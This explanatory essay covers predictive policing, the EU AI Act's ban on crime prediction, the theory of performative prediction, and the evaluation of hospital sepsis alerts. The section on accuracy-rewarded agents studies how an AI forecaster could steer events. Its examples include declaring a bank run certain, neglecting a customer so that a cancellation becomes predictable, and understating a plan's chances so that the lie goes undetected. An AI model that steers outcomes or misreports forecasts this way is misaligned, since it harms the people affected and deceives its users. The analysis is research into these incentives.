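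In Wilson's *Case Closed* (2024), the plaintiffs' lawyers present the settlement as an admission that the programme violated the constitution. Wilson also quotes a deputy's email, found during the case, which said "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison." The sheriff told FOX 13, in *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, that the settlement was "strictly a financial decision" and that he would never apologise. The agreement partly supports both accounts. It states that the checks went beyond the ordinary permission to knock on somebody's door and interfered with family life and liberty. It also records that the sheriff denies liability, and that the court had found the written policies constitutional on their face but left for trial whether deputies had applied them unconstitutionally.

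### Why a forecast about a person needs more evidence

When a flood forecast is wrong, a donor may have paid $43 to a family in Bangladesh that did not need it for a flood. In Pasco, a wrong listing harmed the person listed and relatives who were not on the list. D, the first section's term for the extra loss from acting in vain, is therefore much higher in Pasco than for the flood payments.

Very few people commit serious violence in a given year, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 will commit a certain offence, and that a test flags 90% of future offenders and 5% of everyone else. In a city of 100,000 people, the test flags 90 of the 100 future offenders and 4,995 of the 99,900 others. Only 90 of the 5,085 people flagged, or about 2%, will commit the offence.

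The test is still informative, since a flagged person is about 18 times as likely to offend as the average resident. Whether that justifies a visit depends on D, the harm a mistaken visit does to the person visited. Suppose a visit costs the police 10, the offence does 10,000 of harm, and visiting a future offender prevents one offence in ten. If D is zero, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1%, so visiting everyone who is flagged is worthwhile. If D is 10, the threshold rises to about 2.0%, just above the 1.8% chance that a flagged person will offend. If D is 200, as it might be for months of late-night visits, the threshold is 17.5%.

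These figures depend on the assumption that visits work. If visits prevent nothing, no forecast is accurate enough to justify them, and Chicago's evaluation found no clear evidence that contact with the police prevented shootings. Visits could even make matters worse, as criminologists told McGrory and Bedi that aggressive policing makes young offenders more likely to reoffend. Such an effect would be outcome feedback, as when a bank causes a default by raising the interest rate.

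Police can reduce false flags by starting with a group in which the offence is more common. If 1 person in 20 will offend, and the test works equally well, nearly half of those flagged will offend. Police agencies in neighbouring Pinellas County monitor teenagers only if they are already on probation or home detention and have had at least five felony arrests in a year. Social workers and counsellors join the visits. A test is likely to work less well within such a group, because its members resemble each other, but the agencies start with much stronger evidence than Pasco had for many of its targets.

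Mistakes about people are also harder to discover and reverse. Pasco's manual included no way for residents to check whether they were on the list or to appeal. Campaigners had to sue for documents about the programme. According to Southern Legal Counsel, which led the case, a Florida appeals court ruled that the sheriff had broken public records law by withholding them. In Chicago, deleting a score from the police dashboard would not remove it from the arrest reports that other agencies had already seen.

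### The case for intervening early

A small minority of offenders commit most crimes, and a shooting that isn't prevented can kill someone. Some criminologists therefore argue that missing an offender harms society more than wrongly flagging someone. In the example above, the test flags about 55 other people for every future offender it finds. That could be acceptable if being flagged led only to something most people would welcome or at least not mind.

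Saunders and colleagues argue that false positives matter less when the treatment is benign and inexpensive, and can become a huge problem when it is invasive or harmful. Their study did not compare the two kinds of treatment. Only one Chicago district offered a formal preventive programme, in which the commander or a deputy visited listed people with somebody from a non-profit that arranged services for former offenders. Fewer than 5% of the people on the list lived in that district, and the researchers could not tell whether any of them received help.

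There is better evidence for focused deterrence, in which police warn active offenders about the consequences of further violence and often offer them support. A 2012 review that Saunders and colleagues cite found it promising. But in the programs it covered, police and community members chose the participants without a predictive model, and most of the studies measured crime in an area instead of following the participants.

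Authorities in Chicago used the same scores for help and for punishment. The county sheriff used them in a voluntary programme that taught people in custody to manage anger and resolve conflicts. Police commanders could use them to select people for tougher prosecution. One cut-off can't suit both uses, because mistakenly offering someone a class does far less harm than mistakenly seeking a longer sentence.

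Chicago's "custom notifications" were supposed to connect people at risk with social services, but a person who received one could face harsher charges if the police arrested them again. In Pasco, the help consisted mainly of a palm-sized card with the names and phone numbers of 20 organisations. Still, three of the parents McGrory and Bedi interviewed did not object to the visits, and two of them welcomed the deputies' involvement with their teenagers. An agency that asked families first could have helped these parents without imposing visits on the others.

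### What European law bans

The EU's AI Act prohibits some forecasts about people regardless of their accuracy. Under Article 5(1)(d), as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), nobody may sell or use an AI system to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of somebody's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

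The scope of the ban therefore depends largely on the word "solely". The European Commission published non-binding guidelines in February 2025. They mention characteristics such as nationality, place of birth, debt and type of car, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. A developer can't escape the ban by adding a token extra factor, because any other factor has to be real, substantial and meaningful. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines exclude forecasts about places from the ban, so a system like PredPol's would remain legal. They also exclude forecasts of administrative offences. The ban can cover a private company that acts for the police, or a bank that profiles customers to meet its duty to detect money laundering.

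It is unclear how the ban would apply to the American lists. Chicago's first model predicted who would be murdered, not who would commit a crime. Later versions predicted both, but the police could have argued that arrests are verifiable facts and that officers made the final decisions. However, an old arrest is not evidence that someone was involved in a particular new crime. Pasco's points system may have been too simple to count as AI, but a separate part of its programme comes closer to what the law is meant to prevent. The programme's manual, quoted in the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted*, described using school and child-welfare records to identify children who might become criminals.

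The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since that August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover, according to Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). About a year after the guidelines came out, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action over the Act's prohibitions.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 5(1)(d) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. These bans were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. A delay to the rules for high-risk systems matters more for crime forecasts. These rules, which include duties such as human oversight, generally cover systems that assess individuals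 but fall outside the Article 5(1)(d) ban. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

In Britain, which is outside the EU, the Ministry of Justice has studied whether data can improve predictions of who will kill. The civil liberties group Statewatch revealed the Homicide Prediction Project in April 2025 through freedom of information requests. By then the ministry had renamed it Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment. Statewatch feared that the project would lead to a system used in practice and that it drew on data about people with no convictions. The ministry replied that it had used data only on convicted offenders, that the project was for research only, and that it would publish a report. False positives in a study of stored records do little harm unless police or probation officers act on them.

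## The theory of forecasts that change their own outcomes

When police visit someone who is forecast to offend, the visit may prevent an offence or help to provoke one, so the forecast can prove wrong or right because officers acted on it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone, because people would react to any forecast that carried authority, and their reactions would invalidate it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the question from Morgenstern to machine learning in their survey *Performative Prediction*. Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcome it predicts.

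### Whether a public forecast can come true

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which have no effect on events, from public ones. They asked whether a public forecast could still come true after people reacted to it. Herbert Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the expected loser (an underdog effect). All three concluded that an accurate public forecast exists as long as the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

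Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing of a square. The forecast runs from 0 to 100% along the bottom, the resulting outcome runs from 0 to 100% up the side, and the two are equal along the diagonal. A curve shows the outcome after people react to each forecast. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the outcome can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, because the outcome can't exceed 100%. If the curve can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. A forecast at that point, which mathematicians call a fixed point, comes true after everyone has reacted.

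For example, suppose a company forecasts how many security incidents it will have next week, and its staff take more care when the forecast is higher. If the number of incidents is always 10 minus half the forecast, a forecast of 0 leads to 10 incidents and a forecast of 10 leads to 5. The fixed point is about 6.67, because a forecast of 6.67 leads to about 6.67 incidents.

The proof doesn't include a method for finding this number. But if the company first forecasts 0 and then each week forecasts whatever happened the week before, its forecasts will be 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and so on, settling near 6.67.

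An inaccurate forecast can lead to fewer incidents than the accurate one. If the company announced a forecast of 10 every week, 5 incidents would follow, compared with 6.67 after the accurate forecast. But the announced forecast would be too high by 5, and staff who noticed might stop reacting to it, which would make incidents rise again.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, extended the question from single forecasts to machine-learning models. Ordinary theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and P(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once somebody deploys the model. A loss function gives the penalty for each error. They then define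 three terms:

- The performative risk of θ is its average loss on data from P(θ), the data that the model itself brings about.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on data from P(θ). Anyone who retrains a stable model on the data it produced gets the same model back.

A test for optimality evaluates each rival model on the data that rival would itself produce, while a test for stability evaluates every rival on the data the current model produced.

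In repeated retraining, the developer finds the best model for the latest data, deploys it and starts again. This process reaches a stable model if people react weakly enough to the predictions. The condition depends on three quantities. The table also gives these for the company's forecasts, using squared error as the loss.

| | Meaning | Company's value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, ε | The furthest the data can move, on average, when the parameters move by one unit | 0.5 |
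| Smoothness, β | The most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters move by one unit | 2 |
| Strong convexity, γ | The least curvature of the loss, so that a high value means a wrong parameter is clearly worse than the right one | 2 |

Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the company, εβ/γ is 0.5, and the distance between its forecasts and the fixed point does halve each round, from 6.67 to 3.33, 1.67 and 0.83.

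Now suppose staff react three times as strongly, so that incidents equal 10 minus 1.5 times the forecast, but never fall below zero. A forecast of 4 would still be accurate. But ε is now 1.5, above the limit of 1, and a company that starts with a forecast of 3 will next forecast 5.5, 1.75 and 7.375, and then alternate between 0 and 10 forever. The alternation continues because a forecast of 10 makes staff careful enough to prevent every incident, which leads to a forecast of 0 that makes them careless again.

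Weak reactions in the data don't guarantee that retraining will settle if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is a straight line, so the best parameter for any data is at one end of the allowed range. Retraining then keeps jumping from one end to the other, however slightly the data react.

The framework covers outcome feedback and also people who change the information a model sees, such as loan applicants who alter their number of open credit lines to get a better score. Its basic form assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it needs an extension with memory to cover a police record that builds up over the years, as in the urn model.

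### Why a stable model can be a poor one

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe start-ups. Suppose half of them look strong and half look weak, and 70% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones would succeed if nobody published a forecast. Investors read the forecasts, so each 10 percentage points a forecast is above 50% raises the chance of success by 2 points, and each 10 points below 50% lowers it by 2.

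The stable model gives strong start-ups a 75% chance and weak ones 25%. Both figures are exactly right once investors have reacted, and the average squared error is 0.1875. The performatively optimal model gives them 83% and 17%. Both figures are exaggerated, since the true chances become 77% and 23%, but the average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggeration makes the outcomes easier to predict.

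Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to achieve a low performative risk. Learning means fitting the present data better, and steering means moving the data to where the model's errors are smaller. The bolder start-up model's advantage comes only from steering. On the data that the stable model produced, the bolder model's error would have been 0.194, higher than the stable model's.

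If the loss is strongly convex and the data react only weakly to the model, stable and optimal models must be close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2εK/γ, where K is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. Without such conditions, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk of all, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces never give anyone a reason to doubt it. Similarly, a police force that sends every patrol to one district will find crime only there, so its records give it no reason to patrol elsewhere.

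### Accurate forecasts for any kind of reaction

The proofs of 1954 required a continuous reaction, but many institutions react in jumps. A school may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so a tiny change in the forecast can have a large effect. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate forecasts are possible even when reactions jump, and that an algorithm can find them efficiently. These forecasts are accurate on average, both overall and within each group in a chosen collection, and the remaining error roughly halves whenever the amount of data quadruples. The forecaster has to be willing to randomise, and the outcome has to lie within a known range. Under these conditions, Morgenstern was wrong to think that reactions rule out accuracy.

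Perdomo then showed that calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. Suppose an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number just above it is right on average and passes practically any test of calibration. The average squared error is still 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for a fair coin toss. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time, giving a squared error of 0.01.

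A forecast of 100% would be equally accurate, because the event would then happen 99% of the time. If the event is a riot, a forecaster judged on accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that almost always prevents it over the one that almost always causes it.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the argument to models in general, including cases in which people change their features as well as their behaviour. It cites recent work showing that, once reactions are strong, finding a single stable model can be too hard for any known efficient algorithm, so it uses several models instead. An online algorithm updates its model after each new observation, and its regret is the extra loss it has accumulated compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. If the average regret shrinks towards zero, picking at random among the models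 used so far is approximately stable, however people react.

One example is an event that always happens if the forecast is 0.5 or lower and never happens if it is higher. A forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every time. A forecaster who starts at 0 and then uses the average of all outcomes so far will forecast 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.57, getting closer to 0.5 over time. The squared error approaches 0.25, and no fixed forecast would have done better on the same outcomes. Retraining on the whole record, or making small corrections, can therefore prevent the swings caused by retraining on only the latest outcome. The theorem guarantees only stability, so the outcome may still be one that nobody wants.

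Old data also become misleading if the world is changing for other reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models data that come partly from a source that doesn't react to the forecast. Retraining on the latest data then only needs ε to be less than γ/((1 − α)β) to settle down, where α is the smallest share of the data that comes from that source in any round. The company's forecasts that alternated between 0 and 10 could therefore settle down if more than a third of its data came from offices that never saw the forecast.

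The outside source helps to stabilise retraining, but it can also shift the stable model that retraining is trying to reach. In Lee and Zrnic's result, the extra loss from retraining grows with the total distance the stable model moves over time. Retraining can keep up when outside conditions drift slowly, but when they change quickly, each new model fits conditions that no longer hold.

### Learning from people whom the model has influenced

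Organisations usually try a model on a small group before they use it everywhere, but a trial can mislead them if the group reacts to the model. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests new traffic forecasts on users in San Francisco before releasing them across the Bay Area. Drivers avoid the roads where the app forecasts congestion, so the congestion may never form.

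Rodemann and colleagues calculate a bound on how far a model's error in the trial can differ from its error after release. In the worst case, people in the trial react in ways that confirm the forecasts while everybody else reacts in ways that refute them, so the model looks accurate in the trial and then fails after release. The bound depends on the number of people in the trial and on the share of them who changed their behaviour because of the forecasts, which the company can observe.

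Rodemann and colleagues applied the theory to German labour market records from 1975 to 2017. Job centres can use a model to predict who will stay unemployed for a long time, and offer those people training. Training that works makes the prediction less likely to come true. As the centres assign more people to training, the guarantee on how well the model will do elsewhere becomes weaker, so the agency has to choose between changing people's prospects and learning reliably about them. The calculation gives an upper limit on the difference in the model's performance between trial and release, and the actual difference could be much smaller. Retraining the model on data from people who have already reacted to it can also tighten the guarantee, which the researchers describe as surprising.

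### Testing whether a forecast changes anything

An organisation may not know whether its forecasts affect outcomes, and it can't find out by comparing people who received different forecasts. Borrowers a bank rated risky default more often than those it rated safe, but they would probably have done so even without the rating.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning the predictions at random, before anyone deploys a model. The two groups are then alike in everything except the prediction, so a difference in outcomes beyond what chance would explain must come from the prediction. Their formula for the number of people needed in each group is

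N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²),

where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. If the prediction raises the rate from 30% to 40%, N is about 175. If it raises the rate from 30% to 32%, N is about 4,100. These are minimum figures. With groups of that size, the average result only just reaches the usual standard of significance, so about half of such tests would miss the effect. An organisation that wants to detect it four times out of five needs roughly twice as many people.

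Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) and none that they could detect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so small that they detected it only about half the time with samples of 100,000. Because a position on a web page only loosely resembles a forecast, the study is better evidence about the test than about performative prediction in practice.

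The test can miss effects that cancel out. If a warning encourages half its recipients and discourages the other half by the same amount, the averages won't differ. A positive result is therefore more informative than a negative one. For a bank, the test would also mean treating randomly chosen applicants as likely defaulters, which few banks could justify. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate where the effect may be subtle and the test would be unethical, unless some other method can detect the effect.

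### What happens when an agent is rewarded for accuracy

An AI system rewarded only for accurate forecasts may still have a stake in what happens if its forecasts can influence the event. The usual way to reward accuracy is with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect the best score if they report what they really believe. Examples include squared error and the logarithmic score, the latter of which developers use in training large language models. The guarantee of honesty depends on an assumption that McCarthy spelled out in 1956, that the forecaster can't influence the event. Most later work has assumed the same, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

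*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In one of its examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast. The table follows from the paper's formula for how readers react.

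| Forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts match the chance of a run once readers have seen them, but none of the three has the lowest error. An AI that minimises its expected squared error will announce that a run is certain, and the bank will then almost certainly suffer one. If the AI announced 10% instead, the forecast would match the actual chance of a run, and the bank would probably survive.

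Near-certain events are easier to predict than doubtful ones, so a forecaster who can influence an event gains by pushing its probability towards 0 or 100%, and will accept some inaccuracy to do so. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how people react, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never an honest one.

There is also a limit on how dishonest the forecast can be. Under squared error with two outcomes, the gap between the forecast and the true chance is at most the forecast's distance from 50% multiplied by the most that the true chance moves for each point of change in the forecast. The start-up model reaches this limit. Its forecast of 83% is 33 points above 50%, and each point moves the true chance by 0.2 points, so the error is 6.7 points. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, errors above 5 to 10% were common, although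 the simulated worlds were very simple.

These results concern incentives and don't show that current systems manipulate anyone. A model trained only on past events has never been rewarded for influencing events. An incentive to do so appears if developers keep training the model on events that followed its own published forecasts, or choose among models by their accuracy in use. It also appears if the system compares possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score.

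An agent that can act as well as forecast can improve its score more directly, by making the outcome more predictable. Suppose an AI agent manages customer accounts and gives a customer a 60% chance of cancelling. If that forecast is correct, its expected squared error is 0.24. The agent might raise the chance to 95% by neglecting the customer, or lower it to 5% by offering help. If it updates its forecast to match, its expected error falls to about 0.05 in either case. An agent scored only on accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer keeping the customer, and neglect usually takes less effort.

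The problem is worse once the agent has announced a forecast. If it gives a 90% chance that the customer will leave and then persuades them to stay, its squared error is 0.81, compared with 0.01 if it lets them go. Scoring the agent this way would penalize it for preventing the loss it predicted, which is the purpose of acting early.

### Proposed remedies and their limits

One response is to change the scoring rule. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for events with two outcomes, some rules keep the best forecast arbitrarily close to honest if the forecaster's influence has a known limit.

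Such rules penalise errors far more at some probabilities than at others. Suppose that the true chance moves by up to half a point for each point the forecast moves, and that the designer wants errors of at most one percentage point. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their proof, the penalty for a small mistake near 67% is about 65 times the penalty for the same mistake near 50%. An AI trained with this rule might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. The researchers prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar defect, and that no rule can give the guarantee for three or more outcomes. Even where the rule works, the forecaster still prefers some honest forecasts to others, and in the bank example it would favour either the lowest or the highest chance of a run.

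Another approach is to train for stability. The developer holds the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast, so the training never rewards a forecast for the events it causes. Repeated retraining and online algorithms with low regret both work this way, and under suitable conditions they lead to honest forecasts. Prediction markets work similarly if each trader is small. But the result may depend on where the process starts. In the bank example, retraining from a forecast of 59% leads to a forecast of 10%, while retraining from 61% leads to 90%. The AI could therefore cause a run by accident, even though it would have no incentive to cause one.

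Forecasters can also state what would happen under different conditions, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* develops ways to score such forecasts. But when a decision-maker uses them to choose between actions, nobody ever checks the forecast for the action not taken, a problem that Oesterheld and colleagues trace to 2010 work by Othman and Sandholm. Suppose that one plan has a 60% chance of success and another has 10%. If the agent reports both chances honestly, its user will choose the better plan, and the agent's expected squared error will be 0.24. If it claims that the better plan has only a 5% chance, the user will choose the worse one, the agent's expected error will be 0.09, and nobody will discover the lie. The user could remove the incentive to lie by choosing at random, with suitable odds and scoring, but would then sometimes have to carry out the worse plan.

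Making two forecasters compete might also help. If each one's reward is its own score minus the other's, neither gains from making the event easier to predict, because both scores rise together. This works only if they know the same things. A forecaster with better information about one plan would still gain from steering the user towards that plan.

Another proposal is to have the AI forecast what would happen if its forecast had no influence. The company in the earlier example could ask how many incidents there would be if staff saw no forecast. The accurate answer is 10, and if staff reacted to that number as before, only 5 incidents would follow. The company would get both an accurate forecast and fewer incidents. To check the AI's answers, the company would have to withhold the forecast in some randomly chosen weeks and score the AI only on those weeks. If the AI could also act, it would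 have to take no action in those weeks. Withholding one forecast in 20 would cause an average of one extra incident every four weeks. A hospital that withheld one in 20 of its warnings about patients could cause much more serious harm.

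## Warning scores in hospitals and schools

A hospital that responds well to a warning can make the warning look mistaken. Suppose a risk score flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, and leaves 100 others unflagged, 10 of whom deteriorate. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The records now show that 10 patients deteriorated in each group, so 90 of the 100 alerts look like false alarms. If a developer retrains the model on these records, it will give everybody a 10% risk. If the hospital then stops sending alerts, 30 of the next 100 patients like those flagged will deteriorate for lack of extra care.

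In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh found that a model predicting which pneumonia patients would die gave a lower risk to those with asthma, a case Zezulka and Genin discuss in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*. Doctors had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept their death rate low. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat at home, these patients would have lost that care, and doctors would have noticed the mistake when patients rated low-risk started to die. A wrong prediction of a bad outcome is harder to detect if it leads doctors to withhold treatment, because the bad outcome then seems to confirm the prediction.

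### What a sepsis alert does

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids promptly are less likely to die, so many hospitals run software that checks electronic records for warning signs and alerts staff before anyone has diagnosed it. Some systems forecast sepsis hours ahead, while others look for its early signs. A nurse or doctor then examines the patient and may order blood tests, fluids or antibiotics. In the first section's terms, C is small if staff only examine the patient. D, the extra loss from acting in vain, includes the harm from unnecessary treatment. For example, antibiotics can lead to a bowel infection with *Clostridioides difficile*.

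Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, which makes software for patient records. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the model had flagged only 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. The missed cases were the more serious weakness, because a quick bedside check can be worthwhile even if seven in eight alerts are false.

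Later tests also found weaker performance than Epic had reported. Researchers usually measure such models by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the first model's AUC at 0.65, below Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83. A second version had a higher AUC, between 0.82 and 0.92 at four American health systems, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* still found that staff received a great many alerts, most of them false.

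### The Saudi trial

A better AUC doesn't show that alerts save lives. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest randomised test of whether they do, with about 60,000 patients in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. Instead of machine learning, the alert used a simple rule and fired when a patient showed at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

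The software ran on every ward from the start, but at first staff could not see its alerts. The researchers then made the alerts visible on a few wards at a time, in random order, until every ward had them. The hidden alerts identified patients who would have set off a warning, so the researchers could see how staff treated them without one. The table's figures come from a Critical Care Reviews summary of the trial.

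| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts silent | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Risk 15% lower |
| Needed drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | Risk 14% lower |
| Began dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds 20% higher |
| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds 24% higher |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds 30% higher |

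The death rates were almost equal before adjustment, so the main result depends on a statistical correction for time. Because the wards switched over in turn, most patients with visible alerts arrived later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose deaths on wards with silent alerts rose from 3% in the first half of the trial to 4% in the second, and visible alerts cut both rates by 15%. If three-quarters of the silent-alert patients came in the first half and three-quarters of the visible-alert patients in the second, the overall rates would be 3.25% and 3.19%. The raw figures could therefore hide a real benefit. But the size of the estimated benefit depends on how well the model adjusted for the pandemic, and Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as only moderate.

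Treatment also changed only modestly for such a large effect. Among patients who set off an alert, 81% started new antibiotics on wards with visible alerts and 72% on wards with silent ones, while 14% and 7% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours. If the adjusted result is right, the alerts saved about one life for every 206 patients admitted, or about one for every 30 who set off an alert. Only two or three more of those 30 patients would have started antibiotics than with silent alerts. The alerts may have helped mainly by getting the same treatment to patients sooner, but the estimate may also be too high.

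According to the adjusted figures, for every 1,000 admissions, visible alerts would lead to about five fewer deaths, seven more patients starting kidney treatment and one or two more with *C. difficile*. Some patients may have needed kidney treatment only because they survived, but extra treatment could also have caused harm. Most hospitals would probably accept this trade-off if all the figures were reliable, but they would have less reason to if the reduction in deaths came from the adjustment.

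### Smaller trials and weaker comparisons

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven earlier randomised trials with a total of 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were again lower with alerts, by 16%, but the results are compatible with anything from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients with alerts received antibiotics about five minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could explain. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend screening. Their search ended in June 2024, before the Saudi results were published.

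Differences in what happens after an alert may explain why some trials found faster treatment and others did not. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes an emergency department that also notified a pharmacist automatically, and the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. A machine-learning alert in a Thai hospital raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. By contrast, *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested machine-learning alerts in four children's emergency departments. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, 39.0% of children received early treatment with the alerts and 38.9% without them.

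Studies without random assignment have reported larger benefits. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, from Johns Hopkins University, monitored more than 590,000 patients. Sepsis patients were 3.3 percentage points less likely to die if staff responded to the alert within three hours. But staff may respond faster when the diagnosis is clear or the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival on its own. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared the system, as HospiMedica reported in *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026).

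*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a newer system, in which an AI score alerted the hospital's rapid response team without waiting for a nurse or doctor to decide. This team treats patients in sudden decline. After the change, the team went out more often and fewer patients died. The alerts were not assigned at random, so other changes at the hospital could explain the fall in deaths.

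### Accurate predictions that do harm

Sepsis alerts direct extra care to patients who may do badly. Doctors use some other predictions to withhold treatment from patients who are unlikely to benefit. In small cell lung cancer, for example, they use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid burdening the sickest patients with treatment expected to be futile. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how withholding treatment in this way can go wrong even if the model is accurate.

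Their example is a cancer centre that has given radiotherapy to every patient near the end of life and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live at least six months. A model trained on past patients correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented survival figures, the result might look like this:

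| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Six-month survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 additional deaths and helps nobody live longer, since the patients who still receive radiotherapy gain nothing from it. Yet the model now ranks patients better, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would consider the policy a success.

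A calibration test would detect a problem at first, because the model predicted a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would predict 20% and be perfectly calibrated from then on, but in the previous section's terms it would be both stable and harmful. The centre would never see a fast-growing tumour respond to radiotherapy, so nothing in its records would reveal the mistake.

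Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has not improved any patient's outcome. Either every patient received the same treatment as before, or the changes in treatment had no effect.

What a change in AUC means depends on whom the hospital treats and what it did before:

| Policy based on the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
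|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients expected to do badly | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients expected to do badly | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
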